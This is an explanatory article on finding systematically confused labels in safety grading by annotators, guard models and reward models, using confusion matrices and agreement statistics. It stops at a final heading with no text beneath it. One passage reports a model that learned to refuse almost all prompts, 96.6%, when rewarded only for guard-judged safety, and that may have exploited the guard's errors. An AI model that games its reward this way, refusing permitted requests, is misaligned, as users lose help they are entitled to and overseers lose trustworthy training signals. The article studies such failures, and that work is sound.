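# Detecting systematically conflated labels in human and reward-model safety grading

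## What is a confusion matrix, and what does it mean for two labels to be conflated?

A confusion matrix is a table that compares two sets of labels for the same items. For every pair of labels, it shows how many items have the first label in one set and the second label in the other. The idea comes from hearing research, where experimenters recorded which sounds listeners mistook for others. Machine-learning engineers now routinely use these tables to see what a classifier gets wrong.

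In AI safety, the labeled items are mostly prompts that people send to language models and the models' responses. Some labels are wrong by accident, because an annotator was tired or a message was garbled. Others are wrong because graders repeatedly mix up the same two labels. Two labels form a *conflated pair* when a grader or group of graders mixes them up more often, or more one-sidedly, than chance and the other pairs would suggest. Systematic mistakes like these deserve separate attention because a model trained on the labels can learn them.

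### The graders and their labels

A *grader* is anyone or anything that assigns a safety label or score. An *annotator* is a human grader. A *judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade text. A *guard model* is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or not. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers use its scores to train a language model further. Reward models are usually trained on *preference pairs*. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one.

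Graders often learn from other graders. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an example from the Qwen Team, the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen language models. The team had several Qwen models vote on labels for unlabelled text, checked the votes against a small hand-labelled set, and trained the guard model Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples of human-annotated and synthetic data. It then used the guard's verdicts as the reward for training another model. If the first models made a systematic labelling error, the guard could learn it and pass it on to the model trained on its verdicts.

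Graders have to decide different things. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a guard model with its own dataset, has three separate labels for a single exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses. Developers use the first to filter prompts and the second to monitor responses. They need the third for evaluation, to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (*over-refusal*).

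Refusal needs a separate label from harmlessness because a harmless response need not be a refusal. When a user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless. Rao and colleagues tested the effect of treating every "safe" verdict as a refusal. They used F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of refusals a tool catches with the share of its refusal verdicts that are correct. Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 64.1 this way, while GPT-4, prompted to look for refusals, scored 98.1. Llama Guard 2 did better, at 85.0, on harmful prompts alone, where safe responses usually are refusals.

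The Qwen Team encountered the same distinction in training. When they gave a small model a reward of 1 for every output that Qwen3Guard judged safe, and 0 otherwise, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a set of mostly harmful test prompts. With a different reward that also penalised refusals and rewarded helpfulness, the rate ended at 5.3%. The team measured these rates with WildGuard because the model might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes during training.

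The *harm category* names the kind of harm, such as hate or self-harm, and lets a developer filter some kinds more strictly than others. It can also help determine whether a text is classed as harmful at all. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) makes that decision by using fixed rules to combine its predictions about harm category and jailbreak strategy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, relies on Qwen3Guard, which returns a safety label, a category and, for responses, a refusal label.

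*Severity* is how bad the harm is. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), minor harm is short-term and a person recovers without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm often affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. Qwen3Guard's scale is safe, controversial and unsafe, and the user chooses whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe.

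The last kind of label is the *preference* between two responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset, had annotators rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings to train a "cost model", which scores harm. The harmlessness rankings had to place every response already labeled harmless above every response labeled harmful, so a mistake about harm could carry over into the preferences. A reward model produces only scores, which one has to turn into labels before using them in a confusion matrix, for instance by checking which of two responses scored higher.

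### Counting who said what

In the usual layout of a confusion matrix, each row stands for a *reference label*, the label the grader is compared against, and each column stands for a label the grader gave. Some authors swap the rows and columns. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the items on which both sources agree. A reference label can be wrong, and often there is no reference, so the matrix compares two graders with each other.

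In an invented example, annotators A and B each sort the same 600 messages into hate, harassment and violence, giving each message one label. The definitions follow those in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system. A message counts as hate if it attacks people because of their group identity, harassment if it torments or annoys individuals, and violence if it depicts or supports physical violence.

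| | B: hate | B: harassment | B: violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hate** | 120 (60%) | 70 (35%) | 10 (5%) | 200 |
| **A: harassment** | 30 (15%) | 160 (80%) | 10 (5%) | 200 |
| **A: violence** | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 190 (95%) | 200 |
| **Total** | 155 | 235 | 210 | 600 |

A and B agree on 120 + 160 + 190 = 470 messages, or 78.3%. The row percentages in brackets are each count divided by its row total. When A labels a message "hate", B labels it "harassment" 35% of the time and "violence" 5%.

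Dividing by the column totals instead shows how A labeled the messages that B put in each category. Of the 235 messages that B called harassment, A had called 70 (30%) hate. Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neo*, which presents a tool built at Apple for exploring confusion matrices, that the two ways of dividing lead to two standard measures. If A's labels are the reference, the diagonal of the row percentages gives B's *recall* (B finds 60% of the hate), and the diagonal of the column percentages gives B's *precision* (77% of what B calls hate is hate). If B's labels are the reference, the same row figures give A's precision and the column figures give A's recall.

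Row percentages also change less from one batch of messages to another. Suppose the next batch held twice as many messages that A calls hate, and both annotators applied the labels as before. The top row would still be 60%, 35% and 5%, but A's "hate" would make up 46% of B's "harassment", up from 30%.

Neither annotator's labels are the ground truth in this example, so the 70 messages in the top middle cell show only that A and B draw the line between hate and harassment in different places. B may overlook that an insult is aimed at a group, or A may see a group where the sender had one person in mind. Someone has to read the messages to find out.

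### Three patterns with the same accuracy

An agreement rate, or accuracy if one source is the reference, is calculated from the diagonal total and doesn't reflect how the remaining items are distributed, so very different tables can produce the same number. In each of the three tables below, which are also invented, A and B agree on 470 of 600 messages. Each cell lists how many messages B labeled hate, harassment and violence, in that order.

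| Pattern | A: hate | A: harassment | A: violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered error | 156, 22, 22 | 22, 156, 22 | 21, 21, 158 |
| Two-way mixing | 135, 65, 0 | 65, 135, 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
| Absorption | 70, 130, 0 | 0, 200, 0 | 0, 0, 200 |

With scattered error, no pair of labels is confused much more often than the others, and the likely causes are general, such as haste. Two-way mixing affects only one pair, with hate and harassment swapped equally often in both directions and violence not confused with either. In the bottom row, B labels most of A's "hate" messages "harassment" but labels none of A's "harassment" messages "hate". The shift is visible in B's totals, since B used "hate" 70 times and "harassment" 330 times, while A used each 200 times. A classifier trained on B's labels would learn from few examples of hate, and 39% of its "harassment" examples would be messages that A considers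 hateful.

The original table falls between the last two patterns. Hate and harassment account for 100 of the 130 disagreements, and the confusion runs in both directions but leans towards harassment, 70 to 30. A statistical test is needed to judge whether chance alone could produce this imbalance.

Published agreement rates have the same limitation. The crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question and its answer were safe. That figure doesn't show which kinds of harm they disagreed about, or whether some workers were consistently stricter than others.

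Accuracy is especially misleading when a label is rare. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) uses 1,688 items from WildGuard's test set, of which 282 have harmful responses. A grader that called every response harmless would be right 83% of the time. Markov and colleagues found hateful content with threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, so a grader that never applied that label would still be right about it more than 99.9% of the time.

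Even the full matrix can mislead when it shows only counts. Görtler and colleagues point out that the diagonal often holds far more items than any other cell, and that the imbalance grows as a classifier improves, so the remaining confusions become harder to see. In their example, a model that recognises buttons, icons and other elements on phone screens had accuracy that looked good for every element. After switching to row percentages, they found that the model missed many ticked checkboxes and that the errors involved icons.

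### Labels that can both apply

All of this assumes one label per message. Many safety datasets allow more than one, because a message such as a threat against a religious group is both hateful and violent. If A and B must each pick a single label, A may pick hate and B violence, and the message is counted off the diagonal even though both understood it. OpenAI's moderation labels include one for this overlap, "hate/threatening", which *ProGuard* (2025) defines as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group.

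The ordinary confusion matrix does not work when annotators can tick several labels for the same item. *MLCM*, a paper on a multi-label version of the matrix, calls the ordinary one "undefined" in this setting. If annotator A ticks hate and violence and annotator B ticks only hate, B has left out violence rather than mistaken it for hate, and the ordinary matrix has no cell for an omitted label.

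Dataset papers often include a correlation table, which is easy to misread as a confusion matrix. It shows how strongly each pair of labels is correlated within a single set of annotations, on a scale from –1 to 1. In BeaverTails, hate speech and discrimination have a correlation of 0.408. In PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues attribute such high values to real overlap between the categories. For example, fraud by an accountant is both an economic crime and a white-collar crime.

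This is *co-occurrence*, which is different from confusion. Confusion means that two sources give different labels to the same item, so detecting it requires comparing two sources. A high correlation between labels may come from items that deserve both, or from annotators who cannot tell the labels apart and tick both to be safe, and the correlation alone does not distinguish these cases. Two labels that annotators never tick together can still be badly confused if one annotator always picks the first where a colleague picks the second.

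The usual solution is to make a separate two-by-two table for each label. *MLMC* (Doknic, Möller and Kralj, 2025), a tool for comparing multi-label classifiers, counts how often the reference and the classifier both have a given label, how often neither has it, and how often only one does. Görtler and colleagues took this approach with a simple classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, which found about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 mildly toxic comments in the test set.

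Separate tables don't show which label was used in place of which. If B misses hate 70 times and adds harassment 70 times, the tables don't show whether those were the same 70 messages. A table of every possible combination would, but BeaverTails has 14 categories, which makes 16,384 combinations and a matrix with over 268 million cells. It is more practical to take a suspect pair of labels and count the items on which one grader ticked only the first label of the pair and the other grader ticked only the second.

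The list of labels also limits what a confusion matrix can show. Qwen3Guard, for example, groups hate speech, harassment, insults and discrimination into one category, "unethical acts", so a matrix of its categories cannot show mix-ups between hate speech and harassment.

### Comparing labelling teams

Companies use confusion matrices to check the work of people who label data, as well as to test models. Görtler and colleagues conducted a written survey of 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple. Fourteen named model evaluation as their main reason for using the matrices and seven said they looked for patterns of error, but some also described using them for quality control. For quality control, a second team relabels part of a new dataset and uses a matrix to compare its labels with the production team's. One respondent used the matrix to learn whether "certain labels or prompts" were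 causing confusion between the two teams. The quality-control team often shares the matrix with the production team to help it improve in the next round.

The survey is small, covers a single company, and recruited people who already used confusion matrices regularly. It is evidence that the practice exists, but little evidence of how common it is or how well it works.

Markov and colleagues describe a similar check at OpenAI in more detail. Harmful items are rare, so random samples would contain few of them. Instead, for each category, they drew 10 samples that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model considered more likely than not to belong there. Internal auditors labelled these samples, and the annotators' F1 was computed with the auditors' labels as the reference. The team used low scores to identify the categories where annotators needed retraining. However, 20 samples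 per category is a small number, and a category's F1 score doesn't show which other label the annotators used when they disagreed with the auditors. Both sets of labels have to be compared in a single matrix to show that.

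## How can systematic confusion be told from chance disagreement?

In the hate, harassment and violence example, annotators A and B disagreed on 130 of 600 messages. Slips such as misreading a message would account for some of these disagreements, but slips should affect all the labels and go in both directions about equally. An analyst who suspects a conflated pair therefore has to check whether the disagreements are concentrated on that pair and whether they go mostly in one direction.

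### Agreement beyond chance

Analysts usually start with *kappa*, which corrects the agreement rate for luck. Two annotators who labelled at random, but used each label as often as A and B did, would still agree on some messages. Both would pick hate with probability 200/600 × 155/600. Adding the same product for harassment and violence gives a chance agreement of 33.3%. A and B agreed on 78.3%. Kappa divides the agreement they reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached:

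κ = (0.783 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.675

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Computational linguists often consider labels reliable at 0.8 and tolerate values down to 0.67. The kappa for A and B just passes by this convention, but *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) criticises the convention itself.

Kappa doesn't show which pair of labels is being confused, because it depends only on the table's diagonal and how often each annotator used each label. The tables for scattered error, two-way mixing and absorption in the previous section also have the same kappa, 0.675.

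*Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement* (Agresti, 1992) points out that kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of responses, however many are harmful. If half are harmful, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are harmful, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the graders are just as accurate. When an automated judge has high raw agreement but a low kappa, the cause may therefore be a rare label rather than poor grading. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) adds that kappa is sensitive to differences in how often two graders use each label.

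The number of labels matters too. In *Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications* (1999), Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara had annotators mark sentences from newspaper articles as subjective or objective. Two of them agreed on 78.2% of 504 sentences, almost the same rate as A and B. Their kappa was only 0.57, because with two labels they would have agreed on 49% of the sentences by chance.

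### Finding the pair

An analyst can locate the problem by comparing each cell with the count expected by chance, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of messages. For messages that A calls hate and B calls harassment, the expected count is 200 × 235 / 600 = 78.3, and the observed count is 70. For hate and violence, the expected count is 70 and the observed count is 10.

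The hate/harassment and hate/violence cells are both below their expected counts, which is normal when annotators agree most of the time, but the gaps differ in size. B labels 39% of all messages harassment and 35% of the messages A labels hate, so B is hardly less likely to choose harassment when A chooses hate. Agresti gives a formula for the adjusted residual, which divides the gap by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The residual is −1.5 for hate/harassment and −10.9 for hate/violence.

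This comparison treats the two directions of a mix-up separately. A measure called *category distinguishability*, which the statisticians Darroch and McCloud proposed in 1986, combines them. Bruce and Wiebe, in *Word-Sense Distinguishability and Inter-Coder Agreement* (1998), give it as

δ = 1 − (n_ij × n_ji) / (n_ii × n_jj)

where n_ij is the number of items that one annotator labels i and the other labels j. For hate and harassment this is 1 − (70 × 30) / (120 × 160) = 0.891. For each of the other two pairs it is 0.998.

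The gap between 0.891 and 0.998 is easier to judge as odds. Suppose A and B look at the same two messages, and each calls one message hate and the other harassment. The odds that they agree on which is which, rather than having them the opposite way round, are (120 × 160) / (70 × 30), or about 9 to 1. For hate and violence, the odds are 456 to 1. Distinguishability is 1 minus the inverse of these odds.

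Because the formula multiplies the two directions together, it fails when all the confusion runs one way. If either cell is zero, distinguishability is 1, however large the other cell is. The absorption table, in which B moved 130 of A's hate messages to harassment and none back, therefore gets a perfect score:

| Pattern | Kappa | Distinguishability of hate and harassment | A hate, B harassment | A harassment, B hate | McNemar's statistic |
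|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.675 | 0.891 | 70 | 30 | 16 |
| Scattered error | 0.675 | 0.980 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Two-way mixing | 0.675 | 0.768 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Absorption | 0.675 | 1.000 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

### Testing the direction

The last column of the table comes from *McNemar's test*, which uses only the messages that the two annotators label in opposite ways. In the original example, 100 such messages for hate and harassment split 70–30. If neither annotator leaned towards either label, each message would be like a coin toss, and the split would be close to 50–50. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 16 or more about 6 times in 100,000.

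*Bowker's test* extends this to the whole table by adding up the same quantity for every pair of labels. The other two pairs each split 10 to 5 and contribute 1.67 each, bringing the total to 19.3. With three pairs, the test has 3 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 7.81, so the table is clearly lopsided. The hate and harassment pair contributes about 16 of the 19.3.

A one-sided split often means that two graders draw the line in different places. Agresti describes statistical models in which items lie on a continuous scale and each observer has personal cut-off points. Suppose messages vary in how clearly they target a group, and B wants clearer evidence than A before calling something hate. A then labels every message between the two cut-offs as hate, and B labels it as harassment. No message gets the reverse pair of labels, as in the absorption table. If A and B share a cut-off but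 perceive individual messages a little differently, they disagree about messages near the line in both directions equally often, as in two-way mixing. The 70–30 split fits a mixture of the two. Different cut-offs could explain the surplus in one direction, but not the 30 messages that went the other way.

Agresti analysed two pathologists' grades of 118 slides for cervical cancer, which had a kappa of 0.49. He concluded that the pathologists disagreed more because they used the grades at different rates than because they couldn't tell the grades apart. He expected them to agree on a relatively high proportion of slides if they could calibrate themselves to use the grades at the same rates.

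The newspaper study has a similar imbalance. Its two annotators disagreed on 110 sentences. One annotator called 91 of these objective while the other called them subjective, and only 19 went the other way. One of the two had no background in linguistics or computer science, and the other had led the writing of the instructions. The test shows only that they differ, not that the one who led the writing is correct. Wiebe and colleagues looked for such lopsided disagreements because a statistical model can potentially correct them automatically.

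### Small cells, rare labels and many pairs

All of these measures become unreliable when the counts are small. If A and B had labelled 60 messages instead of 600, with the same percentages, McNemar's statistic would have been only 1.6 and the split would have been 7 to 3, which is common in ten tosses of a fair coin.

Distinguishability is even more sensitive to small counts because it depends on four cells at once. An analyst can estimate its uncertainty from the logarithm of the odds, whose standard error is the square root of 1/n_ii + 1/n_jj + 1/n_ij + 1/n_ji, so the smallest count has the most influence. The approximate 95% interval for distinguishability is 0.82 to 0.93 for hate and harassment, and 0.993 to 0.999 for hate and violence. The intervals do not overlap, so small counts do not explain the difference between the pairs.

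Bruce and Wiebe had five annotators choose the dictionary sense of the noun "interest" in 2,369 newspaper passages. Two senses were close in meaning: "readiness to give attention" and "quality of causing attention to be given". For two of the annotators who were new to such work, the distinguishability of these senses was 0.006, which suggests that they couldn't tell them apart at all. But the 95% interval for this estimate runs from below zero to about 0.78. The two annotators had agreed on the second sense only twice. If they had agreed on it four times, with the other counts unchanged, the figure would have been 0.50.

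Rare labels make small cells almost unavoidable. OpenAI found hateful threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts, so a random batch of 600 would contain 0.1 of them on average. Selecting extra items that an annotator has already given the rare label, as OpenAI did for its audits, makes the cells larger but can create a false imbalance. If an auditor doubled the number of messages that A calls hate, the hate/harassment split would change from 70–30 to 140–30, and McNemar's statistic would rise from 16 to 71, although neither annotator had changed. Distinguishability would stay at 0.891 because the doubling affects the numerator and denominator of the fraction equally.

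The more labels there are, the more pairs will appear imbalanced by chance. Eleven labels make 55 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce almost three false alarms on average, even if no pair had a real imbalance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 55 pairs, this raises the threshold for McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 11.

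### Two published matrices

In *Identifying Purpose Behind Electoral Tweets*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Martin (2013) had about 400 crowdworkers label some 2,000 tweets about the 2012 US presidential election, choosing one of eleven purposes for each. Two workers chose the same purpose for a tweet only 43.6% of the time, but they agreed 83.8% of the time on whether it was for something, against something or neither. Most disagreements were therefore between purposes within the same one of these three categories.

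The matrix compares each individual vote with the majority vote for the same tweet. When the majority chose "to ridicule", 60 individual votes (13.1% of the row) were for "to criticize, but none of the above". When the majority chose the latter, 30 votes (8.5% of the row) were for "to ridicule". McNemar's statistic is 10, which would be convincing for a single pair but falls just short of the corrected threshold. The test is only a rough guide because each vote helped to form the majority it is compared with.

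Two other pairs are far more one-sided. Workers chose "criticize" 64 times for tweets that the majority thought pointed out hypocrisy, and made the reverse error 8 times. For tweets pointing out a mistake, the counts were 46 and 5. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that workers used "criticize" as a fallback for less clear messages, which is plausible because the label contains the words "none of the above".

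The same matrix has another imbalance that the paper doesn't discuss. Workers chose "to disagree" 366 times, but the tweets for which it was the majority label received only 183 votes in total. Workers chose "to disagree" 49 times on tweets with the majority label "criticize", but chose "criticize" only 5 times on tweets with the majority label "to disagree". A safety category with a broad name could attract votes in the same way.

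The other matrix comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Comparing the annotators two at a time, the researchers counted 1,448 confusions between negative and neutral, and 420 between positive and neutral, the next most common pair. The first count is 3.4 times the second, though the researchers call the difference an order of magnitude.

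Much of that factor comes from the label frequencies. The final dataset has 1,445 negative tweets and 520 positive ones, so random labelling would produce about 2.8 times as many negative/neutral mix-ups as positive/neutral ones. Negative and neutral are still the harder pair to tell apart, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw counts. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to political commentary in Setswana, which is often indirect or ironic, so a statement of fact can be hard to distinguish from a complaint. The published counts combine both directions of each mix-up, so they can't be used to tell whether one annotator was more inclined than the others to call a tweet negative.

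### What pooling can hide

Both matrices pool many judgements into one table, which produces larger cells but can make one person's habit look like a general problem. Suppose four annotators label 5% of hateful messages as harassment, and a fifth labels 60% of them that way. If all five see the same number of messages, the pooled rate is 16%, which looks as if everyone finds the boundary somewhat unclear. Opposite habits can also cancel out. If one annotator moves 50 messages from hate to harassment and another moves 50 from harassment to hate, the pooled split is even and McNemar's statistic is zero.

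The "interest" study has a real example. The five annotators had an overall kappa of 0.874, well above the usual threshold. But one of them used the sense "quality of causing attention to be given" 149 times, while the others used it between 12 and 44 times. This annotator chose that sense for 131 passages that one experienced colleague had labeled "readiness to give attention", and there were no passages where the two labels were reversed. Distinguishability for these two annotators was still a perfect 1, for the reason given above. The habit was visible only in the label totals and in the tables for each pair of annotators.

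By contrast, two experienced annotators swapped the two senses only twice, once in each direction. This suggests that the senses can be separated, but the evidence is weak because the rarer one seldom came up. Bruce and Wiebe removed the unusual annotator, which raised kappa to 0.898, and also merged the two senses.

Annotators' habits can also change over time. The Setswana annotators had a kappa of 0.76 over the whole project, using a version that assumes all labels are equally likely by chance. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that it was 0.92 in the first batch after training and 0.60 in the last. Two of the three annotators also gave the same label to increasingly long runs of tweets, which may mean that they had stopped considering each tweet carefully. A pooled matrix combines the careful early work with the later work.

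Pooled counts also look more certain than they are. When three annotators split two to one on a tweet, the dissenter disagrees with both colleagues, so the tweet counts twice. The 1,448 negative/neutral confusions came from fewer than 800 tweets. Becker and Agresti (1992), in *Log-Linear Modelling of Pairwise Interobserver Agreement on a Categorical Scale*, recalculate their estimates with one item left out at a time and use the variation between the results to get a standard error. This standard error allows for the double counting, which an ordinary test on the pooled counts would ignore.

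### Why a pattern matters more than the amount

Random mistakes, unlike systematic ones, tend to average out when a model has enough training data. Reidsma and Carletta tested the difference in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with a known correct label and a feature that helped predict it, then corrupted the labels to different degrees. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with their corrupted labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a developer normally has, and once against the correct ones.

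Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas, and its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the simulated annotator instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy because the test labels had the same bias. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when a feature predicted the label very strongly, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the feature was weak.

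The simulation used a single feature and one kind of systematic error, while real annotators make a mixture of errors, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to safety data. Even outside the simulation, though, a test set with the same bias as the training set can't reveal that bias.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. The test has to allow for the empty diagonal in the table of label pairs, since all items with matching labels have been removed. Agresti's survey and the "interest" study both use the *quasi-independence* model, which does this.

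However, the check finds nothing when applied to A and B. A chose hate in 80 of the 130 disagreements, and B chose harassment in 75. Based on how often each annotator chose each label in the disagreements, the model predicts 68.7 messages in the hate/harassment cell, close to the actual 70. With only three labels, the totals almost determine the table, so the check can miss a confusion that the cell counts and McNemar's test make obvious. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge that it will miss some patterns. For complicated cases, they recommend simulating the suspected kind and amount of disagreement and measuring how much it affects the trained model.

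## How can confusions be estimated without correct labels?

Comparing two annotators doesn't show which one is right. With correct labels, an analyst could read a grader's error rates from the row percentages of the confusion matrix. Researchers call a table of such rates a *noise transition matrix*, or T. Entry T_ij is the probability that an item whose true label is i is labeled j.

Safety datasets rarely come with correct labels, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate T from the flawed labels alone. These methods need repetition, such as several graders labelling the same item, or similar texts that should have the same label. They also rely on assumptions that conflated pairs often violate.

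### Several graders per item

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model for items that several graders have labelled. Every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and every grader has a separate confusion matrix. The model assumes that graders err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one grader's vote gives no information about another's. If graders A, B and C give an item the labels a, b and c, the probability that its true label is i is

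P(i | a, b, c) ∝ π_i × T^A_ia × T^B_ib × T^C_ic

where π_i is the share of all items with true label i. The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every label and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The analyst starts with neither the true labels nor the matrices, but can calculate either from the other. The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between them:

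1. Give each item a provisional probability for each label, such as the share of graders who chose it.
2. Use these probabilities to count up each grader's matrix. An item that is 80% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.8 of an unsafe item and 0.2 of a safe one. Update π in the same way.
3. Recalculate each item's probabilities with the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

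Suppose the algorithm has finished and 30% of items are unsafe. Grader A is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe items. B and C each catch 90% of unsafe items but clear only 60% of safe ones. A labels a new item safe, while B and C label it unsafe. A majority vote would make it unsafe, but the model compares two products:

- unsafe: 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.012
- safe: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.106

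The probability that the item is unsafe is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.106), or about 10%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a formula for two labels in which each vote multiplies the odds that the item is unsafe by a factor that depends on who voted and which label they chose. An "unsafe" from B multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, because B often raises false alarms, while a "safe" from B would have divided them by 6. A's "safe" divides them by 19.

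The "true label" in this model is the hidden variable that best explains how the graders agree, so the confusion matrix for a grader with a defensible minority standard will also show many apparent errors.

### One label per item and a classifier

Many datasets have only one label per item. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a classifier in place of additional graders. The method needs the recorded labels and, for every item, the classifier's probability for each label. These probabilities must be held out, meaning that they come from a classifier that was not trained on that item. Cross-validation produces them by training on part of the data, predicting the rest, and rotating the parts.

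The analyst first sets a threshold for each label j, which is the classifier's average probability for j among the items recorded as j:

t_j = average of p_j over all items recorded as j

An item probably belongs to label j if its p_j is at least t_j. If several labels meet this condition, the item goes to the one with the highest probability. If none does, the item is not counted.

The thresholds account for the classifier being more confident about some labels than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 for hate and 0.8 for harassment, and the classifier gives a message recorded as harassment a 0.45 probability of hate and a 0.55 probability of harassment. Choosing the label with the higher probability would confirm the recorded label. Confident learning instead counts the message as probable hate, because only the probability of hate exceeds its threshold.

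Counting the items this way produces the *confident joint*. Its rows are the recorded labels and its columns are the probable true labels, the reverse of the usual layout. In an invented dataset of 1,000 messages it might look like this:

| | Probably hate | Probably harassment | Counted | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded as hate** | 180 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| **Recorded as harassment** | 20 | 540 | 560 | 700 |

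Because some messages dropped out, the analyst scales each row up to its full size, giving 225 and 75 in the top row and 25 and 675 in the bottom row. Dividing each entry by its column total gives the transition matrix. Of the 250 messages that are probably hate, 25 (10%) are labeled harassment, and of the 750 that are probably harassment, 75 (10%) are labeled hate. The error rates are equal, but three times as many errors go from harassment to hate as the other way because harassment is three times as common.

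The confident joint can also expose faults in the list of labels. Northcutt and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it has two classes for the maillot, a type of swimsuit. A classifier cannot learn a difference that doesn't exist, so it divides its probability between the two classes. Both thresholds are then low, and small variations move many images from each class into the other. This produces two large off-diagonal cells, as in the two-way mixing table.

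When one category contains another, the estimated confusions are more one-sided. The method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled "projectile", the parent class. A missile is a projectile, so the label is imprecise rather than false. Overlapping safety categories, such as harassment and bullying, could produce a similar pattern. But a large count in a cell may also mean that the classifier is too weak to separate two distinct labels.

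### The labels of similar texts

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) uses neighbour consensus, which also works with one label per item but doesn't require training a classifier on those labels. The method assumes that an item and its two nearest neighbours in the dataset have the same unknown true label. Their three recorded labels can then be treated as three gradings of one item.

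For two labels, let p be the share of items that are truly unsafe, e₁ the probability that an unsafe item carries the label "safe", and e₂ the probability that a safe item carries the label "unsafe". If the errors on the three items are independent, "unsafe" labels occur singly, in pairs and in threes with these probabilities:

- m₁ = P(unsafe) = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂
- m₂ = P(unsafe, unsafe) = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₂²
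- m₃ = P(unsafe, unsafe, unsafe) = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

The left-hand sides come from counting labels in the dataset, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the counts give 0.31, 0.199 and 0.1543. Let s be the sum of 1 − e₁ and e₂, and q their product. Rearranging the equations gives

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.9

q = s × m₁ − m₂ = 0.08

The two numbers that add up to 0.9 and multiply to 0.08 are 0.8 and 0.1. So annotators label 80% of the unsafe items and 10% of the safe items "unsafe", which means they miss 20% of the unsafe items. The first equation then gives p = 30%.

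With K labels there are K + K² + K³ equations, and a computer searches for the matrix that fits them best. Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied this method in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023) to 11 datasets used to make language models harmless, including one built from BeaverTails. They used a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, then compared embeddings to find each text's neighbours.

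Whether neighbours share a true label depends on the quality of the embeddings. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested neighbour consensus, confident learning and a third method on text and tabular data with about 30% of the labels corrupted. They measured how far the estimated matrix was from the true one, which with two labels is the average error in the two error rates. This was around 0.1 or more on most of the datasets, compared with about 0.05 on a standard set of small photographs. An error of 0.1 means that a true rate of 30% could be estimated as 20% or 40%. Guessing 50% for both rates would give an error of 0.2.

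Embeddings encode uninformative words such as "the" and "is", so texts can look similar for irrelevant reasons. In safety data, a question about how to poison a dog and one about how to treat a poisoned dog share most of their words but have different labels. Zhu and colleagues improved the estimates by giving less weight to the parts of the embedding that had little connection with the recorded labels.

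### Why three labels, and which label is which

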